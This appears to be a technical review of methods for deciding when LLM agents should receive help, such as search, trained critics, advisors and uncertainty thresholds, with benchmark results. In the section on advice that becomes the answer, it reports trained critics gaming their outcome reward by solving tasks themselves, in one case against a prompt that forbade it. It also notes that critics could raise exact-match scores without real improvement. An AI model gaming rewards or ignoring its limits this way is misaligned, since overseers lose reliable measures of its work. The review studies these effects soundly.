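An uncertainty threshold is based on the assumption that a more uncertain agent benefits more from help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this assumption for a different kind of intervention, extra computation. On most of the benchmarks, the agent proposes five actions, tries each for a few steps in a copy of the environment, and takes the one that scores best. The paper measured how the benefit of this search correlated with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

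| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | −0.33 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking facts) | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| APPS (programming problems) | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

On fact-checking, high entropy was a reason to search with Llama and a reason not to with the other two models. Their explanation is that an agent can be uncertain because it has several good options, which a search can compare, or because it lacks the information to judge any of them, in which case a search may only compound its mistakes. If the benefit rises with entropy at a rate b in the first kind of state and falls at a rate a in the second, and a share p of states are of the second kind, the overall relationship is roughly

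b − (a + b)p

This changes sign at p = b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, high entropy is a bad sign when more than half of the states lack information.

Their test of this explanation gave mixed results. Adding the right evidence to HotPotQA prompts raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.31, as predicted. But restricting the available evidence, which should have lowered the correlation, raised it to 0.12. The reversals were measured, but the reason for them is still uncertain.

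The DIAL controller learns the direction separately for each agent and benchmark. During 50 practice attempts, it chooses at random at each step whether to measure the benefit of a search. It labels each measured step 1 if the best candidate from the search scores higher than the agent's own action, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicts the label from features such as entropy and the number of steps taken, with a penalty that removes features of little use. DIAL searches when the predicted probability of a 1 is above 0.5.

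VoS differs from DIAL and the controller from Zhang and colleagues in that it measures effects at every step of an attempt, so it can learn which step is best. The VoS paper describes the other two as measuring effects only at states that a trigger selects. This is misleading if it suggests that they look only where the agent seems uncertain, because DIAL uses a coin flip to avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues used a fixed number of states per task.

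DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with six methods that don't learn the direction. When Li, Huang and colleagues reversed the signs of everything it had learned, Qwen3-4B's success fell from 95.2% to 58.2% on HotPotQA and from 43.8% to 20.6% on WebShop. A controller that has the direction wrong does more harm than one that is merely inaccurate, because it intervenes in the states where help is least useful.

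Those success rates depend on a search that has access to the benchmark's scoring. On HotPotQA, the search compares candidates partly by how well they match the correct answer, which helps explain why searching at every step raised success from 49% to 97%. A deployed agent doesn't have the correct answer, and in the VoS experiments DIAL's controller used memory-based guidance instead. With that guidance, the controller gained at most one point on AppWorld, but it nearly matched VoS on ALFWorld with Gemma online (82.0% against 82.6%) and slightly beat it on WebShop with Qwen online (66.0 against 65.6).

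DIAL's yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish harmful searches from useless ones. The agent's own action is normally one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't score lower than that action in the trial. This may explain DIAL's result on Plancraft, a benchmark about crafting items in Minecraft, where searching hurts performance. Qwen3-4B succeeded 29.8% of the time alone, 22.8% when it always searched and 23.3% with DIAL. DIAL searched less often there, but it avoided only 0.5 points of the 7-point drop.

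### When the available help is weak

Learning the effect of an intervention is useful only if the intervention has an effect. Zhang and colleagues found that their method reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, where the agent could hand over to the expert planner, but by only 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotPotQA, where the intervention was asking the same model to answer again. In a small ALFWorld trial, they had the agent reflect or make a new plan instead of handing over to the planner. In each of four versions, this did better than continuing in at most one of eight cases, and every controller learned to quit.

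Some interventions help only under certain conditions. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tests a controller called CIR on agents that sometimes receive out-of-date observations. CIR predicts the outcome with and without refreshing the agent's view, then refreshes it only if it predicts that this will help. Over 300 attempts, CIR turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. When observations were two steps old, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 69.3%. CIR never intervened when the observations were accurate.

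Even a monitor that has learned only to predict failure can be useful if the intervention that follows is good enough. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained one with 0.6 billion parameters, the same size as the critic that did so much damage in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. It stops coding attempts that seem likely to fail, using a threshold meant to stop no more than 25% of the successful ones. When the agent restarted from scratch after being stopped, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 66.6% without the monitor. It solved 71.8% with a restart procedure designed to account for the useful edits a failed attempt may contain.

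## Training the advice an agent receives

A controller can intervene at a good moment and still fail because its help is poor. VoS and the critic from Vasudev and colleagues both got different results depending on the content of the help, which came from prompted models or fixed text. Several groups have instead trained a model, also called a critic, to write advice for the agent.

### Rewarding advice by the final result

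Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, introduced a method called Caddie. It trains the critic by trial and error and leaves the agent unchanged. Both start as Qwen3-4B. Training repeats four operations:

1. The agent works on a training task until it reaches a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic reads the trajectory so far and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis and some advice.
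3. The agent continues from that step 16 times, once with each critique added to its history, until the attempt ends.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the critiques that led to success more likely and the others less likely.

The reward for critique i is the average final reward of the N continuations that follow it:

R_i = (1/N) Σ_n R(τ^{i,n})

The main experiments use N = 1, so the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage compares each critique with the others written at the same step:

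Â_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent in the knife task has picked up the dirty knife and walked to countertop 1, and the critic writes four critiques instead of 16. One says that the knife still needs washing. The others recommend putting it down, looking for a second knife and opening more cabinets. If only the first leads to success, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first critique gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, the procedure would discard the group because it wouldn't show which advice was better.

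With one continuation per critique, useless advice gets full credit whenever the agent happens to succeed. These errors average out over many groups, and using five continuations per critique instead of one led to similar final results.

The advantage compares each critique with the others in its group, not with giving no advice. If every critique does some harm, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's average reward without advice. If two critiques have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and the agent alone gets 0.4, this version reinforces both, while the group comparison reinforces only the better one. In their trial, this version improved quickly but later fell behind the group comparison, though 20 tasks were too few for a reliable ranking. Both versions require the critic to write a critique every time, so it never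 learns when to give no advice.

### Letting the agent call its critic

During training, the critic gives feedback at a step chosen at random from the first ten (from steps 2 to 10 in ALFWorld). In use, the agent decides when to get feedback. Its prompt describes the critic as a tool it can call up to three times per attempt. The agent can't include a specific question in the call, and the critic reads the history and returns general feedback.

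The prompts in these experiments encourage routine reviews, so an agent can get help even with an error it hasn't noticed, like the unwashed knife. The ALFWorld prompt includes an instruction to request at least one review and to prefer a review over speculative exploration, and reviews don't count towards the 50-action limit. Without such encouragement, agents may not request reviews at all. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, offered their trained advisor as a tool and found that frontier models rarely used it.

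Anthropic sells a similar tool, announced in *The advisor strategy* (2026), that lets a smaller Claude model consult a larger one while working on a task. Anthropic lists typical times to do this, such as before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, or before declaring the task complete. The advisor is a general-purpose model that was not trained on the results of its advice.

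Polezhaev and colleagues also tried training the critic at the steps where the agent chose to call it. This critic did about as well on its own task but transferred less consistently to other agents and tasks. They suggest that different agents call the critic in different situations, so training only on one agent's calls covers too narrow a range of situations.

Giving critiques on a fixed schedule sometimes works better than letting the agent decide when to receive them. In one set of MuSiQue runs with a single critique per attempt, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 25.9% of the time when the critique always came at step 4 and 19.1% when the agent chose the timing. Polezhaev and colleagues selected their four published comparisons because the fixed step did better, so these cases don't show how often that happens. They also describe calling the critic with a fixed probability at each step, but give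 no results for it.

With a fixed schedule, it is hard to choose the step at which to give advice. With the same critic and Qwen3-4B as the agent, success was 22.1% with advice at step 2, 17.8% at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. With a second critic, trained with five continuations per critique, success was only 13.8% with advice at step 3. The agent alone had scored 21.6% in the main experiment, so badly timed advice from a trained critic may be worse than none. Some of these jumps remain unexplained. The reason was clear in an airline customer-service task, where advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had already committed to it.

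### Results with the original agent

Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for ALFWorld and for two versions of MuSiQue. In one version the agent searches 20 passages supplied with the question, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. The table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen3-4B. The agent had eight attempts per task and chose when to call the critic. "Prompted" critics were given instructions but not trained for the role.

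| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The most informative comparison is between Caddie and the prompted Qwen3-4B critic, because both start from the same weights and the agent has the same opportunity to call each. Training added about 24 points with supplied passages and 29 on ALFWorld, but only 5 with Wikipedia, where the untrained critic had already provided about half of the total gain. Caddie's lead there over Kimi K3, a far larger model from Moonshot AI, is within the margin of error.

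The ALFWorld result also involved some generalization. The critic trained on only three of the six types of chore (placing, heating and examining objects), with at most 12 actions per attempt, but was tested on all six types with up to 50 actions. Still, the 49.7% success rate is far below the rates above 90% that small agents have reached on ALFWorld when they were trained with reinforcement learning themselves.

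### Other agents and other tasks

The MuSiQue critics also helped agents that they had never advised in training. These are success rates in per cent on the same 200 questions:

| Agent | Passages, alone | Passages, prompted Kimi K3 critic | Passages, Caddie | Wikipedia, alone | Wikipedia, Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
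| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

Every agent gained at least 9 points with supplied passages, but with Wikipedia, only Kimi K3's gain was clearly more than noise. When Kimi K3 acted as its own critic, its success rate fell from 38.6% to 30.2%, so a capable model does not always give useful advice.

Kimi K3 scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the setup held it back. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer after minor clean-up, and the agents had room for only 8,192 tokens of history. Under those conditions, Qwen3-4B with its trained critic beat unaided Kimi K3 by 46.9% to 38.6%, but this is weak evidence that the pair is better at research. A critic rewarded for exact matches might also learn to correct the wording of answers, which would raise scores without improving the search.

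Polezhaev and colleagues then applied both MuSiQue critics to tasks unlike those they were trained on. DeepDive requires web searches to answer obscure questions. In the retail and airline tasks from τ³-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings under company rules.

| Agent | Task | Alone | Critic trained on passages | Critic trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
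| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 27.0 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Retail | 44.7 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Retail | 50.3 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4 | 75.6 | 78.1 |

Advice lowered success in one of the twelve cases. With the critic trained on supplied passages, Qwen3.8-27B dropped 4.3 points on DeepDive. That is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference, so the drop could be chance. Several of the gains could be chance too. For example, the rise from 74.4% to 78.1% on the airline tasks is less than one task on average, because there were only 20 tasks. The published error estimates measure variation between repeated runs of the same tasks and leave out the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

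If the drop is real, it may be because the critic's advice suited the agent it trained with. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and did best after advice to make a specific search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and did best after advice to stop and answer. A critic that learned to make an agent like Qwen3-4B search more could therefore cause needless searches by an agent like Qwen3.8-27B. But Polezhaev and colleagues found these differences with the Wikipedia critic, not the one that lowered success.

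### Why attempts with advice look better

Polezhaev and colleagues also compared attempts in which the agent received advice with attempts at the same tasks without a critic. The advised attempts succeeded more often in all six combinations of agent and task. They warn that the comparison is not a causal estimate, because the agent chose when to call the critic.

Suppose an agent finds the passage it needs to answer a question in half of its attempts. When it does, it calls the critic before answering and is right 80% of the time. When it doesn't, it gives up without calling. Even if the advice has no effect, the advised attempts succeed 80% of the time, compared with 40% for attempts without a critic. Comparing attempts at the same tasks doesn't remove this bias, because the agent calls the critic in the attempts that are going well. An agent that calls only when stuck would create the opposite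 bias and make good advice look harmful.

The success rates in the tables avoid this problem by counting every attempt, whether or not the agent called the critic. They measure the effect of having the critic available, including the effect of the changed prompt. To measure the effect of the advice itself, researchers could let the agent call the critic as usual, then return real advice for a random half of the calls and a neutral message for the rest. The finding about which advice suits which agent would need a similar test, because the critic chose its advice after seeing how the attempt was going.

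### When the best advice is the answer

Caddie rewards advice only for the final result, so the reward doesn't favour guidance over a complete solution. A hint that leads the agent to succeed 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7, while a correct solution that the agent always copies gets the maximum of 1. On problems that need no further information from the environment, a critic can therefore maximise its reward by solving the problem itself.

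Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, it increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow. An operator who only wants right answers may not mind, but such a critic's help is limited by its own ability to solve problems, so it is of little use to a stronger agent.

This shortcut is harder in tasks that require searching or acting, but still possible. The MuSiQue critic's prompt forbade it to answer the question. Yet in two of the successful DeepDive attempts that Polezhaev and colleagues print, the critic's advice was the title the question asked for and an instruction to submit it. In a retail task, the advice was an exact function call with the item's number. The critic had only the evidence the agent had already found, so confirming that this evidence was sufficient may have been useful. But some of the transfer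 results reflect a second model solving the task rather than one that has learned to give general guidance.

### Learning from a stronger model's feedback

Training Caddie requires restoring the environment to the same state 16 times. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding advice that a stronger model would give or approve of. The critics it trains advise coding agents every five or ten steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

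Claude Opus 4.6 wrote feedback on agents' attempts at 500 training problems. It checked each attempt for 12 kinds of error, such as repeated steps or a misunderstood problem, and added one or two sentences of guidance. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to reproduce this feedback. They also kept feedback from failed attempts, reasoning that failure depends more on the agent than on the model giving the feedback.

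The small critics learned to identify errors much as the teacher did, but their guidance was vaguer. A separate model judged 67% of the teacher's guidance to be both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's guidance pointed in the right direction but lacked detail, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The 4-billion-parameter critic therefore went through a second training stage. It wrote ten critiques at each point, Claude Opus picked the best and worst, and the critic was trained to prefer the best to the worst, using the same kind of pairwise loss as Zhai and colleagues' scorer.

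These are the percentages of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified. The 4B critic went through both training stages and the 8B critic only the first.

| Agent | Alone | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
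| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

With 500 bugs, even the smallest gain, Qwen3-32B's 5.6 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain, GLM-4.7-Flash's, came partly from submitting patches more often. The model submitted a patch in 36.0% of its attempts alone and in 83.4% with the 8B critic, while the share of submitted patches that worked fell from 60% to 45%. After step 100 of 150, the critic's prompt includes an instruction to recommend submitting, so a simple reminder might have produced some of the improvement. The untrained critic had the same instruction and produced about half of the gain. GPT-OSS-120B is better evidence for the training, because it already submitted a patch 95% of the time without a critic. The untrained critic lowered its success rate by 3.6 points, and the trained 4B critic raised it by 14.4.

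Gandhi and colleagues did not allow the critic to suggest specific commands or code changes. When they lifted this restriction with Claude Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, but the agent was largely copying. In 23 of 50 tasks, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came straight from the critic, compared with one task in 50 under the restriction. The researchers call this "backseat driving", and it works when the critic is the better programmer. Training the 8B critic on detailed feedback gave slightly worse results than training it on general feedback (12.6% against 13.8% with Qwen3-32B as the agent), but the difference was six bugs and could be chance.

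The critic's fixed schedule can also make it repetitive. In one attempt it intervened 13 times, and several of its messages described the same loop and suggested much the same fix. The agent stopped acting on them.

### Advice for models with closed weights

Advisor Models, a method from Asawa and colleagues, trains advisors for models that outsiders can use but not modify. Like Caddie, it rewards the advisor based on the agent's final result. The main difference is that Caddie compares different critiques from the same point in one attempt, while Advisor Models scores advice over a whole response or attempt. The advice can come before the agent starts, after a first draft or at regular intervals.

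On a set of income-tax calculations, the advisor comments on the agent's first answer and the agent revises it. GPT-4.1 mini alone was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had not been trained with that model. The test had only 25 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

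In a test with software bugs, the aim was to save steps. The reward was 0 for an unresolved bug and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75 and one in 30 steps earned 0.625. The advisor spoke every five steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone resolved 61.2% of the bugs in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained advisor cut this to 13.7 steps, but the success rate fell to 52.6%. After training, the agent needed 14.4 steps and again resolved 61.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 31.7 to 26.3 steps with the same advisor, a reduction of 17%. (The paper's abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with a 24.6% reduction, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash.) All the bugs came from a single Python library, so the advisor may have learned its way around that library more than how to advise programmers.

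Training didn't help on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor needs something to learn that the agent doesn't already know.

### Critics for finished attempts and changing agents

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a critic called Agent-RRM on judgements written by GPT-OSS-120B. It reads a completed attempt and produces its reasoning, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. When Qwen3-8B read the critique and tried again, its success on GAIA's text questions rose from 21.4% to 25.2%, though some of that gain may come from having a second try. The critic was more useful for training the agent. An agent rewarded only for correct answers reached 34.0%. Adding Agent-RRM's scores to the reward raised this to 36.9%, and also training on critique-guided retries raised it to 43.7%, with no critic at test time.

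Advice on a finished attempt may not suit one still in progress. When Polezhaev and colleagues used Agent-RRM during airline tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate fell from 74.4% to 49.4%. In a retail example, the customer had decided to cancel an order, but Agent-RRM's feedback covered the earlier plan to exchange the product and included praise for the agent's tool calls. The agent then passed the case to a human instead of cancelling the order.

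If the agent itself is learning, good advice can also go out of date. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, address this with ECHO, which trains the agent and critic together. The agent attempts a task and gets a score s_o. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent retries the whole task with each one. If a retry scores s_r, the critic's reward is

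r = ln[ (1 − s_o + η)/(1 − s_r + η) ], with η = 0.1

This formula gives 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15, because the last improvements are the hardest. Much of that difference disappears in training. All eight critiques have the same s_o, so it cancels out when the method subtracts the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between groups. The remaining effect is extra weight on the difference between a good retry and a perfect one. In ALFWorld, where every score is 0 or 1, the formula has no effect.

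With ECHO, Qwen3-4B reached 90.0 on WebShop and 91.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 82.4 and 87.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Late in training on WebShop, retries with a critique scored 7.5 points higher than the first attempt, while retries without one scored only 0.2 points higher. But ECHO's critic receives the official score of the first attempt, which is rarely available outside training.

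When Li, Jiang and colleagues froze the critic, the agent's scores fell to 83.6 on WebShop and 85.8% on ALFWorld. They take this as evidence that a frozen critic becomes outdated as the agent improves. However, they apparently froze it from the start, so the result may only show that an untrained critic gives worse advice.

Caddie tests this more directly. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent itself, Qwen3-4B, on MuSiQue with supplied passages until its success rate levelled off at 49.7%. The critic that had added 25 points to the original agent's success rate added only 2 to the trained agent's. A new critic, trained with the trained agent, raised the rate to 63.6%. With Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, though, the old critic added 4.8 points to the trained agent's success rate, slightly more than the new critic's 3.7.

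## Deciding when to intervene without training

A trained critic can lose most of its value when the agent changes. Training-free methods reduce this problem because they use a prompt, a fixed rule or a threshold on an existing signal to decide when to intervene. The simplest intervene at every step. Others wait until the agent seems unsure, or prompt a language model to judge how the attempt is going.

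### Reflecting at every step or at fixed intervals

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) mainly changes one instruction in the agent's prompt. The agent has to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before each move, whereas a ReAct agent plans its next actions. The prompt also includes one worked example, with reflections written by GPT-4o-mini. The method has no signal or threshold for deciding when to reflect, because the agent reflects before every action.

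In one printed run, the agent had to cool some lettuce. It typed the "cool" command at the countertop and got the reply "Nothing happens". In its next reflection, it worked out that it had to be at the fridge, so it went there and cooled the lettuce. Reflection might also have prevented the unwashed-knife error, but only if the agent had noticed that the knife was still dirty.

The table shows success rates in per cent on 134 ALFWorld tasks and on 211 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

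| Agent | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 93.3 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 66.4 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 60.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 58.8 |

The gains vary a lot. On ALFWorld, the small Llama model solved 42 more tasks and the large one only three more. With the small model, Kim and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the agent only to state its situation, the goal or both. None did appreciably better than ReAct on ALFWorld. A prompt that asked the agent to state both and then plan its next action reached 39.6%, still far below ReflAct.

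Kim and colleagues compared ReflAct on ALFWorld with ReAct and an agent that wrote no thoughts. ReflAct was never the only one of the three to fail a task, and they conclude that reflection introduces no new kinds of failure. But ReflAct and the agent without thoughts could both have failed tasks that ReAct solved, so ReflAct's disruption rate relative to ReAct could still be above zero.

An always-on method makes the agent reflect even when it doesn't need to. GPT-4o solved 76.1% of the ALFWorld tasks without writing any thoughts, so on most tasks the reflections were unnecessary. They are only slightly longer than ReAct's thoughts, so they add little text for an agent that already reasons before acting. Self-assessment at every step can also do harm, as it did when GPT-5.1 had to estimate its progress on WebShop.

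The earlier methods Reflexion and CRITIC use reflection more sparingly. After an attempt fails, Reflexion has the agent write down what went wrong and gives it those notes for the next attempt. It therefore works only when failure can be detected and the task can be restarted. Adding Reflexion to ReflAct raised GPT-4o's ALFWorld success rate from 93.3% to 94.8%, a gain of two tasks. CRITIC has a model check its work with external tools. Li and colleagues adapted it for their VoS experiments, where the critic could also stay silent.

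*RefRea*, by Mai, Yin and colleagues, has the agent reflect at fixed intervals and tests whether each reflection is trustworthy. One model proposes an action using the latest reflection, and a second proposes one using only reflections that have already led to a reward. If the wording of the two actions has a similarity below 0.8, the method discards the latest reflection and samples a new action, up to five times. With Qwen2-72B as the agent, RefRea averaged 51.95 on ScienceWorld, compared with 33.3 for ReAct and 42.87 for Reflexion. However, it relies on rewards during the task, which ScienceWorld provides but ALFWorld and most real tasks don't.

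### Asking the agent how confident it is

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes AUQ, a method in which the agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each action and briefly explains any doubts. Both stay in its history, where they may make it more cautious later. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, normally 0.85, the agent reconsiders the action before taking it.

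The prompt for this second look includes the agent's own explanation, so the agent has a specific doubt to address. It samples N = 3 new proposals and can refine each of them up to three times. It then takes the action with the highest score:

S(a) = (1/N) Σ_k c_k · 1[a_k = a]

Here a_k is the action in proposal k, c_k is the agent's confidence in it, and 1[a_k = a] is 1 if that action is a and 0 otherwise.

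Suppose the agent is holding the dirty knife and gives a confidence of 0.7 for going to the countertop. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the agent samples three proposals. Two are to go to the sink, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one is to go to the countertop, with a confidence of 0.95. The sink scores (0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5 and the countertop scores 0.95/3 ≈ 0.32, so the agent goes to the sink.

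Zhang and colleagues tested AUQ on 140 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Their results table, which doesn't name the agent's model, gives these success rates in per cent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Review of every action | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5 | 37.1 |
| AUQ, confidence kept in history only | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| AUQ, reconsidering only | 72.9 | 38.6 |
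| AUQ, both | 74.3 | 42.9 |

Most of the gain came from reconsidering uncertain actions. Some of that may come from sampling several actions, because AUQ's lead over the six-sample vote is only about one standard error on each benchmark. AUQ beat reviewing every action by about eight points or more, but that review didn't sample several alternatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being selective.

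On ALFWorld, AUQ solved 20 tasks that ReAct failed and failed five that ReAct solved, a split too uneven to be plausible as chance. The paper describes these as 14.3% of ReAct's failures and 3.6% of its successes, but they are shares of all 140 tasks. ReAct failed 51 tasks and solved 89, so the recovery rate is 20/51 ≈ 39% and the disruption rate is 5/89 ≈ 5.6%. By the break-even formula of Vasudev and colleagues, interventions with these rates help any agent that fails more than

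0.056/(0.392 + 0.056) ≈ 12.5%

of its tasks. The best ALFWorld agents now fail less often than that. In one of the disruptions, the agent had correctly found a pen, but its confidence was slightly too low. On reconsidering, it wondered whether the pen was a pencil, went off to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

The threshold was a coarse control. In a separate test, raising τ from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that the agent reconsidered from 35.5% to 77.3%, probably because the agent tends to state a few round numbers, so a small change in τ can affect many steps at once. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, or six more tasks out of 140, but this took about 3,300 more model responses because the agent draws at least three samples each time it reconsiders a step. The paper's count of API calls appears to treat each reconsidered step as one call, so it would understate this increase.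 A threshold of 0.95 triggered reconsideration even more often, but success fell to 90.0%.

Some agents almost never express doubt. Li and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps. No threshold can separate those steps, so a controller that relies on stated confidence must reconsider all of them or none. Zhang and colleagues warn that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters are worse at expressing uncertainty, but the Gemma result shows that larger models can have the problem too.

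Confidence may also become informative only when it is too late to help. For the ReAct agent on ALFWorld, confidence at the last step separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.913, but the lowest confidence during the attempt did so with an AUROC of only 0.667. Reconsidering can make matters worse, since the agent's confidence often rose more in failed attempts than in successful ones as it became convinced that a bad plan was right.

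A threshold on each step also misses uncertainty that builds up over many steps. If an agent is 95% sure of each of 20 actions, its chance of making no error is 0.95^20 ≈ 36%, assuming errors are independent, even though no step falls below a threshold of 0.85. Agents often recover from errors, so the product usually underestimates their chance of success, but a controller could still treat a low product as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* adapts a method for tracking uncertainty across steps to agents that repair software.

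### Measuring uncertainty from token probabilities

An agent doesn't have to state its confidence if the operator can read the probabilities with which its model chose each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at one time. Three common measures for an action of L tokens are

- total surprise: −Σ_i log p_i
- average surprise: −(1/L) Σ_i log p_i
- mean token entropy: (1/L) Σ_i H_i, where H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v)

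Here p_i is the probability of the token the model generated at position i, and p_i(v) is the probability it assigned to each possible token v. Perplexity is usually defined as the exponential of average surprise, so the two always rank actions in the same order, and either works with a suitable threshold.

Suppose the agent with the dirty knife produces "go to sinkbasin 1" with the invented probabilities below. At the third token, the probabilities are 0.40 for "sink", 0.35 for "counter" and 0.25 for "cabinet". Where the chosen token has probability 0.95, a single alternative has the other 0.05.

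| Token | Probability | −log p | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| to | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| sink | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| basin | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The perplexity is e^0.204 ≈ 1.23. Nearly all the uncertainty is about where to go, and averaging dilutes it. If the same command had five more tokens that the agent was certain of, the average surprise would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, although the agent would be just as unsure where to go. Total surprise avoids this dilution but tends to be higher for long commands.

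None of these measures detects a mistake the agent is sure about. In the original knife run, the agent seems to have treated the knife as already clean, so it may have given "go to countertop 1" a probability close to 1. In that case, a threshold on any of the three measures would not have flagged the action.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty threshold to decide when a small model should hand one action to a larger model. The small model writes its reasoning first, then chooses an action in a separate response. If the action's uncertainty is above the threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

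Uncertainty was measured on the action because it was more informative there than on the reasoning. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from Qwen3-80B's ALFWorld attempts as helpful or unhelpful. Mean token entropy identified the unhelpful steps with an AUROC of 0.710 when computed on the action and 0.596 on the reasoning. Methods that sample several answers and compare their meanings did no better than the three simple measures.

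To set the threshold, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the value that would have produced an average of five handovers per attempt. This method doesn't require knowing which attempts succeeded. In the ALFWorld test with GPT-5.2 as the larger model, the average was only about 3.6, because GPT-5.2's actions changed what happened afterwards. The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld tasks, with average surprise as the signal.

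| Agent | Success % | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3 | 0 | $9.22 |
| Handover at random steps | 77.0 | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Handover at uncertain steps | 80.8 | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3 | 9,898 | about $45 |

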